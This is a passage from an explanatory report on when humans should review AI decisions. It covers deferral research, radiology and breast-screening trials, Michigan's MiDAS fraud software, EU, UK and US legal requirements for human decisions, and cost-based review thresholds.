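Here x is all the information the system has about the case. Suppose two of the insurer's claims both have a confidence score of 0.7. One is a motor claim of a kind that reviewers get right 95% of the time, and the other rests on foreign hospital records, which reviewers read correctly only 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 sends both claims to review, while the learned rule sends only the motor claim.

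Mozannar and Sontag's method trains a single network with "defer" as an extra output beside "pay" and "refuse". For every past claim, training raises the probability of the correct answer, and also of "defer" if the human reviewer got that claim right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this procedure learns the ideal rule. According to Muric and Minton, later researchers extended the approach to choosing between several experts. Others proved that finding the best combination of a simple linear model and a deferral rule is, in general, computationally intractable, so in practice an organisation has to accept an approximation.

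Getting the data is usually harder than doing the computation. The organisation needs cases for which it has both a reviewer's decision and the right answer, and the right answer has to come from someone else, because otherwise the reviewer is right by definition. The cases must include some that the model now settles alone. The organisation has no human decisions on these, so it would have to send some of them to reviewers as an experiment. If reviewers see the model's answer in daily work, they must see it in the experiment too. A new model or a change of staff can make the estimates out of date.

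Konuk and colleagues had data that few organisations have. They used ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries, and took the diagnosis from laboratory examination of the tissue as the correct answer. Sixty-six doctors assessed the scans, with about 14 assessing each one. The researchers simulated a system that passed the model's least certain cases to a doctor, and counted the errors made by both the model and the doctors.

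With the right threshold, the combination of doctors and model did better than either alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse, consistent with the accuracy condition. The best coverage was 60% with one way of estimating certainty and 95% with another. On scans from types of machine absent from the model's training data, the combination scored about 4% higher than either doctors or model on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cancers and false alarms, and used 75% less of the doctors' time. When the hospital or machine was unfamiliar, doctors had to decide more of the cases to get the best results.

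Those figures show each system at its best threshold, which a hospital would have to find in advance. The simulation also used assessments the doctors had already given, so it can't show how they would have decided if they had seen the model's answer.

### Two surveys of the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. They expressed the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

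People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). It also did worse than the better of the two on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as "pay or refuse" (g = −0.27).

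These findings fit the accuracy condition, but they are weaker evidence against a review queue than they may seem. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most of the experiments therefore resemble an insurer that sends every claim to a reviewer, not just the doubtful ones. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The baseline is also hard to beat, because if people and AI are about equally good, picking whichever scored higher partly rewards luck. Results varied widely between experiments, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any single organisation.

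A second survey covers generative AI, systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier survey. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Combinations that divided the work between people and AI tended to do better, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

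Only 171 of the 1,955 results come with a measurement of the AI working alone, so most researchers in this field still can't say whether the person in their experiment improved on the machine. The survey's automation is another weakness. Its researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a second AI agent, from a different model family, for larger checks, but they acknowledge that the two agents could make similar mistakes. The intervals of the two surveys overlap, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

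### Radiologists shown an AI's predictions

Average results don't explain why a skilled person given good advice would do worse than the advice alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the reason in an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Some read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

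The AI ranked the cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85. A perfect combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to those probabilities but did not become more accurate on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

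The average showed no change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI improved radiologists' decisions when it confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the decisions of those who had been highly confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues describe what the radiologists did with a formula in log-odds, the scale used above for combining models:

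reported log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

Someone who combines the two correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 4. The correct probability is then 0.80. A radiologist with these weights would report about 0.59, compared with 0.50 if they ignored the AI.

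Underweighting good advice wastes some of its value but can't by itself make a decision worse than it would be without the advice. The harm came from a second error, in which the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Adding the log-odds of two models that were given the same repair invoice is the same mistake. When the AI gave a condition a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, but combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

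Because of these errors, the best policy in the study rarely shows a radiologist the AI's prediction. It assigns most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the prediction. An insurer that shows its reviewers the model's answer by default should therefore also test whether they decide better without it.

The evidence has limits. The study used the five specialists' opinion as the right answer rather than biopsies, although the results held under several other definitions. The radiologists also varied in their response, with 48% improving with the AI's help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI gave a plain recommendation instead of a probability, and people again gave too much weight to their own first judgment.

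Behaviour in a working hospital may differ. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right, or just stopped questioning its findings. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone, because we would also need an independent source for the correct answer in each disputed case.

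### One reader or two in breast screening

The strongest evidence for using a score to decide how much human review each case gets comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

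Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, published the breakdown by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers detected. A second reader had very little to find among the other women, unless the first reader and the AI were both missing cancers there.

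*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over the whole trial, the AI procedure found 338 cancers and standard reading found 262. False alarms were about equally common in the two groups. The AI procedure needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 for standard reading.

Missed cancers take longer to show up. The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI procedure and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up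 to 20%, so the result passed narrowly, with the upper end of the interval at an 18% increase.

There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The result is therefore weak evidence for the "fewer missed cancer cases" reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It better supports the conclusion that halving the number of readers for most women did not cause a large rise in missed cancers.

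Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. About two-thirds of the rise comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and about a third from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Some of the additional cancers were *in situ* (not spread into surrounding tissue), and a few might never have harmed the patient. But the improvement held for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones, which makes overdiagnosis less likely to be the whole explanation.

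The trial doesn't show that the AI could have cleared anyone alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the images. All the readings took place at one centre, where 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that comes closer to testing full automation. One radiologist plus AI met that trial's standard for detecting at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone also met the standard, detecting 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists.

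### Fraud findings in Michigan

In a much worse example, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraud in October 2013. The software searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

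The agency later re-examined the findings issued up to August 2015. It concluded that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the roughly 22,600 findings that involved staff.

Decisions involving staff had a far lower error rate, but the comparison does not test the effect of human review. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. "Played a part" could mean anything from investigating a case to clicking a button. The figures also cover only findings of fraud and leave out everyone whom staff cleared, rightly or wrongly, so they cannot be used to calculate the reviewers' overall accuracy.

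Even so, about 10,000 people received a false finding of fraud after an employee was involved. The staff followed a process that treated silence as evidence of guilt, and a reviewer who accepts that premise will confirm the same mistakes. Even if the staff made better decisions than the software, we can conclude little from that about whether anyone should have used the software.

### What better models may change

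As a model improves, reviewers must be more accurate to improve its decisions. If the model's accuracy on the insurer's weaker group rose from 57.5% to 92%, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would go from raising accuracy a lot to lowering it slightly. The remaining errors may also be harder for a person to notice. Adding a person could therefore start to lower accuracy on tasks where people used to be more accurate than the model and the combination did best.

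The older experiments' results may not hold for newer models. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' study was an academic model from 2019 that read only the X-ray. Some of the radiologists' advantage came from the clinical history, so a model that also reads the doctor's notes could reduce it. The Swedish trial used one version of one product on women screened in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers planned to store the mammograms to test later versions on them. Even the 2026 survey includes only peer-reviewed work, and many of its experiments probably used models that their developers have since replaced.

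Better models haven't made review unnecessary everywhere. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the questions and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. An organisation that replaces its model should therefore measure the new one together with its reviewers, because a small rise in the model's own accuracy doesn't show how much review it will need.

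### Reasons for review other than accuracy

An organisation may want a person to decide even where the model is more accurate, partly so that someone is accountable for the decision. A customer whose claim an insurer refuses can ask an employee to explain and defend the refusal, and a manager or a court can hold that employee to the answer. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to the radiologist satisfies existing medical and legal requirements, while the rules for an AI that reads mammograms alone remain uncertain.

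Another reason is that people affected by a decision may have a claim to be heard. In Michigan, many claimants could have explained the mismatch in their records to anyone who asked. Such a hearing brings in new information, so it can also improve accuracy. But many people would think it unfair to label someone a fraudster without hearing from them, even if the finding was correct.

A person can also make an exception. Suppose a customer misses the insurer's deadline because she was in a coma. The model correctly predicts that the policy requires a refusal, and a test against past decisions would count that answer as right. A reviewer with the authority to waive the deadline can change what the right answer should be, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

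Human review for these reasons adds wrong decisions when the reviewer is less accurate than the model. If the insurer had its reviewers, who are 90% accurate, check every claim scored 0.95, it would make 300 more wrong decisions a day in order to have a person responsible. It could get much of the same benefit with fewer added errors by offering a human decision to any customer who objects. Those customers are also the most likely to have information that the model lacks. But the offer does little for people who never learn that a decision has gone against them, as happened to many in Michigan. Some laws require human involvement regardless of its effect on accuracy. Where full automation is ruled out, the useful comparison is between a person with the model's help and a person without it.

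### The objection to nominal oversight

Ben Green argues that requirements of this kind often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He first argues, from empirical evidence, that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They miss the algorithm's errors and override it when it is right.

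Green's second point is that the promise of oversight lets a government adopt an unreliable algorithm it could not otherwise defend, by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame. This shields the managers who bought the system and the company that built it, even though they have the most control. Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine that evidence.

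In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), hospital staff raised a similar worry about an AI that would check X-rays to see whether a feeding tube is in the right place. Several doubted that a junior doctor would have the confidence to overrule it. Some doctors feared that they would become "lazy" and might not open the X-ray at all if the AI filled in the report. In either case, a doctor would formally have the final say, but the AI would mostly make the decision.

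The Swedish radiologists kept the final decision, and the screening results held up with far fewer readings, which suggests that some oversight works. This example supports Green's remedy more than it refutes his criticism, because the researchers tested the whole arrangement in a randomised trial before recommending it. Few organisations that promise human review have comparable evidence.

Defenders of oversight can also answer that a poor check may be better than none. If Michigan was going to use its software regardless, a claimant was probably better off with an employee involved. Green's objection is to that assumption. If the promise of human review is what gets a bad system approved, the fair comparison is between using the system with review and not using it at all.

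Human review can also be justified for reasons other than accuracy, since a reviewer can listen, explain and make exceptions without outperforming the model. This justification holds only if the reviewer has time to consider the case, access to the facts and the authority to change the result. An employee who confirms hundreds of answers a day and can't change them doesn't make decisions more accurate or give customers a hearing. The insurer can check for this in its records by looking at how often reviewers change the model's answer and how often an independent adjuster agrees with the change.

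## When the law requires a human decision

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved in a decision, whether or not that makes the decision more accurate. The broadest such rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that routes cases by score therefore has to know which ones a person has really decided.

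### Article 22 and its exceptions

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for the rule to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

Suppose the invented insurer operates in the EU and its model refuses a motor claim with a confidence of 0.95. Nobody reviews the refusal, and it denies the customer money that may be due under a contract, so the decision meets all three conditions. The same is true of all 6,000 claims that the insurer settles without review each day. Article 22 covers payments as well as refusals, although a customer who is paid in full has little reason to object.

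The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the insurer can break it even if no customer complains. Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

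The insurer would probably rely on the contract exception, but it could be difficult to show that automation is "necessary". On a strict reading, automation is cheaper but not necessary, because employees could settle every claim. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities favoured a narrow reading but accepted that an exceptional volume of cases can make automation necessary. An insurer with 10,000 claims a day could make that argument, though it might not succeed. If it does, the insurer can continue to use the model to settle the stronger claims, as long as any customer who objects can reach a person.

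A stricter rule applies to health data. An organisation may base an automated decision on them only if it has suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A travel claim that rests on hospital records may therefore need a human reviewer even when a similar claim for lost luggage does not, regardless of either claim's confidence score.

The judgment also affects how an organisation builds its score. Where national law authorises automated decisions, the safeguards must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors. The Court did not mention calibration, but an organisation that has never compared its scores with outcomes would struggle to show that its procedures are appropriate.

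### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

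The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that defence. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, and producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe borrowers no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

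Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the buyer uses it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, SCHUFA's score counted as one because of a factual finding about the banks. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically and only information when another weighs it against a customer's income and history. A company that sells scores therefore can't tell from its own software whether Article 22 applies to it and has to find out how its customers use the scores.

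If the insurer bought its fraud probabilities from a vendor and refused nearly every claim whose probability exceeded a certain threshold, the vendor would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. The confidence score is a less obvious case because it determines who settles the claim, whereas SCHUFA's score in practice determined the result. A low confidence score that only sends a claim to a conscientious reviewer probably has no significant effect, unless the review causes a long delay.

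The judgment does not directly settle what happens when the insurer's own reviewer simply confirms the model's answer. The insurer runs both the model and the review, so it can explain the decision, and the gap that worried the Court does not arise. But the same result follows if the reviewer contributes nothing, because the decision still rests solely on automated processing. The 2018 guidelines adopt this interpretation and require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

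The Court gave no percentage for "almost all", and the rate of agreement with a model is ambiguous evidence of whether reviewers decide for themselves, because careful reviewers should agree often with a good model and less often with a weak one. The insurer's model is right on 2,300 of the 4,000 claims in its queue. Reviewers who are right 96% of the time, both when the model is right and when it is wrong, would confirm 2,276 of its 4,000 answers, or 57%. If they confirmed 99%, the insurer would struggle to show that they had decided the claims themselves. All 10,000 of the insurer's daily decisions could then come under Article 22, rather than 6,000.

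*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because people formally in charge may rely too heavily on a machine's output. The SCHUFA test deals with the extreme case, where the decision almost always follows the score. It gives little guidance on a reviewer who reads each file but starts from the model's answer and rarely moves far from it.

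### Has Article 22 been amended?

Article 22 of the GDPR had not been amended by mid-November 2026, but the European Commission had proposed an amendment. On 19 November 2025, it published two packages of changes to the EU's digital laws, both known as the Digital Omnibus. The package amending the AI Act has since become law, but the one that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

The Commission's GDPR proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have settled the argument over "necessary" by applying the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The insurer could then have automated its claims with much less legal risk. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

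Governments were also unconvinced by the change on automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February 2026, was a first attempt at a common position for the member states. The German news site netzpolitik.org published the draft and reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that it deleted the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also describes the change as dropped.

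The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists changes to access requests, breach reports and several other matters, but none to automated decisions. This suggests that the October position also leaves Article 22 unchanged, though the summary may have omitted a change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the Commission's idea could still return in the negotiations.

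### The right to an explanation

A second credit case established how much an organisation must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, then asked what the company should disclose.

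In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had rejected a customer as a poor credit risk, but the information she received, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving her the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scoring company to list other people's scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check its answer.

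The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The company had to explain the calculation even if it was complex. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision, or give their view of it, without knowing the reasons for it.

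According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the EU, one acceptable method could be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The insurer might tell a customer that it refused her claim because the repair invoice predates the accident, and that it would have paid if the invoice had been dated later. Telling her that the model's confidence score was 95% would not give her the reasons for the refusal.

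A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision had done. A vendor's promise of confidentiality therefore doesn't by itself justify refusing an explanation.

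The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a reviewer genuinely decided a claim, the customer can still ask for her personal data, which may include the claim's scores, but this judgment does not entitle her to an explanation of the model's logic. Human review can therefore leave a customer with a weaker right to an explanation than full automation would.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, including those where a person made the final decision. Someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't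 already provide it.

Article 86 covers only systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. For insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so the invented insurer's motor and travel claims appear to fall outside it. If a reviewer really decides one of those claims, neither Article 86 nor the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires the insurer to explain what the model did, although insurance law may require it to give reasons for a refusal.

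### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 14 also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system recommends decisions to them. A developer could try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still miss the model's errors. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

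The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face in security footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Under such a rule, police could not have acted on the "93% match" to Robert Dillon until two people had checked it. But EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate, so the rule might not protect someone in his position.

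These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Omnibus postponed them. Under the political agreement in May, rules for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and biometrics will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026.

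Digital Policy Alert records that the May agreement also set fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the rules that define those systems apply.

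### The United Kingdom, California and Arizona

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The Act allows most automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on health data and other sensitive information remain restricted. A British insurer could therefore use a model to refuse a motor claim without proving that automation was necessary, but it would face tighter restrictions if the decision relied on hospital records.

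Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A token reviewer doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but the Act doesn't specify how much a reviewer has to do. The government can make regulations that settle whether human involvement is meaningful in particular cases.

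California's privacy agency has more specific rules on automated decision-making technology. They cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the system, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Insurance claims are not on the list of covered decisions.

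A separate California law from September 2026 concerns firing decisions made by AI alone. It matters to the insurer as an employer, for example if software scores its claims staff and recommends dismissals, but it does not affect customers' claims.

Under Arizona's HB 2175, whether a case needs human review depends on the model's answer, regardless of its confidence. A health insurer's medical director must individually review any claim or request for prior approval before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The insurer can still approve claims automatically.

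| Rule | Decisions covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | In force, not amended |
| AI Act Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
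| California privacy rules | Lending, housing, education, work and healthcare | In force since January 2026; existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| California law on AI-only firing | Dismissals | Adopted in September 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers' denials for lack of medical necessity | In force since July 2026 |

A single confidence threshold doesn't suit a rule like Arizona's, under which a refusal scored 0.99 needs a reviewer but a payment scored 0.91 does not. Suppose the invented insurer had to follow such a rule, and 1,500 of its 6,000 high-scoring answers were refusals. Reviewing those refusals would cost $9,000 a day and reduce the errors among them from 75 to 60, saving $3,000, so the insurer's total daily cost would rise from $116,000 to $122,000. In return, every customer it refused would have had a person look at the claim.

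Other American states are adding similar duties for their own agencies. Spatola cites a policy brief that describes human review obligations and other controls in states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. He welcomes these efforts but warns that lawmakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

### What a reviewer needs

These rules agree most clearly that a reviewer must have the authority to change the result. The AI Act and California's rules both state this. Formal authority may not be enough, however. Reviewers have less authority than their job description suggests if they need a manager's signature to overrule the model but not to confirm it, or if their bonus depends on agreeing with it.

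A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. Arizona requires a medical director for medical questions. California's rules require someone who can interpret the output. In the insurer's case, that includes distinguishing the fraud probability from the confidence score. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

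The reviewer also needs information beyond the score. Someone who sees only "refuse, 0.95" can do little except agree. Under the 2018 European guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and California's rules also require the reviewer to analyze other relevant information. When a customer contests a decision under Article 22, the reviewer needs to see her objection too, or her right to give her point of view has no effect. Michigan's unemployment agency would not have met this standard, since many claimants never saw its questionnaire.

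None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, but the other requirements depend on reviewers having enough time. If the insurer's reviewers cost $36 an hour, its $6 per review pays for ten minutes, and 4,000 reviews a day require about 83 people working eight hours each. With 20 people, each claim would get 2.4 minutes. A reviewer who had to open the file, read the customer's letter and form an independent view in that time would often have to accept the model's answer, even with the legal authority to overrule it.

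## Choosing which cases go to a reviewer

An organisation with competent reviewers still has to decide which cases to send them. The law determines this for some cases. For the rest, the organisation can compare the cost of acting on the model's answer with the cost of having someone check it.

### The cost rule

Suppose an answer has a calibrated confidence score of c. If the organisation acts on the answer, it can expect to lose (1 − c) times the cost of an error. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays for the review and still bears the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Acting without review is therefore cheaper when

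(1 − c) × error cost < review cost + reviewer error rate × error cost

Dividing by the error cost and rearranging gives the threshold:

c > 1 − reviewer error rate − review cost / error cost

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper reports no experiments.

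A wrong decision costs the invented insurer $200, a reviewer's time costs $6 per claim, and reviewers are wrong on 4% of claims. Its threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 6/200 = 0.93. Acting on an answer scored 0.95 costs $10 on average, and acting on one scored 0.575 costs $85. Sending either claim to a reviewer costs $14 on average, with $6 for the reviewer's time and $8 for the reviewer's errors.

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total per day |
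|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Full review | 10,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Threshold of 0.93 | 4,000 | $24,000 | $92,000 | $116,000 |

The earlier threshold of 0.9 gives the same result, because no claim scores between 0.9 and 0.93. Most of the saving comes from having reviewers at all, and choosing their cases well saves another $24,000 a day.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, because inflated scores could let every claim through without review. An insurer that doubts its scores can instead take a set of labelled claims, calculate the total cost at each possible threshold and choose the one with the lowest cost.

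### What reviewer errors do to the threshold

If the insurer assumed that its reviewers never made mistakes, its threshold would rise to 0.97. Both groups of claims score below that, so every claim would go to review. The insurer would expect to pay $60,000 a day and would actually pay $140,000.

Claims scored 0.95 are worth reviewing only if the reviewer error rate is below 2%. The insurer therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of that rate. To measure a 4% error rate to within one percentage point, it would have to double-check about 1,500 reviews.

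Reviewer errors also put a ceiling on the threshold:

| Cost of an error | Threshold if reviewers are wrong on 4% | Threshold if reviewers are never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| $200 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| $2,000 | 0.957 | 0.997 |
| $20,000 | 0.9597 | 0.9997 |

The threshold never exceeds 0.96, however expensive an error is, because above that score the reviewer is more likely than the model to be wrong. An insurer facing very expensive errors would gain more from better reviewers or a second reviewer than from a higher threshold.

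### A round-number threshold in a factory

Many organisations start with a round confidence threshold such as 0.90. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It acts on an answer only if the confidence score is at least 0.90 and the probability of the most likely defect is at least 0.10 higher than that of the next most likely. Otherwise, a person inspects the image.

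| Confidence score | Test images | Wrong answers | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Review |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Review |
| 0.90 or higher | 33 | 0 | Automatic decision |

The model was right on 268 of the 270 images, but the rule sent 237 of them to review to catch two errors. Even with perfect inspectors, this is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than about 119 reviews. Inspectors who were wrong 4% of the time would misjudge about nine of the 237 images, while the model misjudged two.

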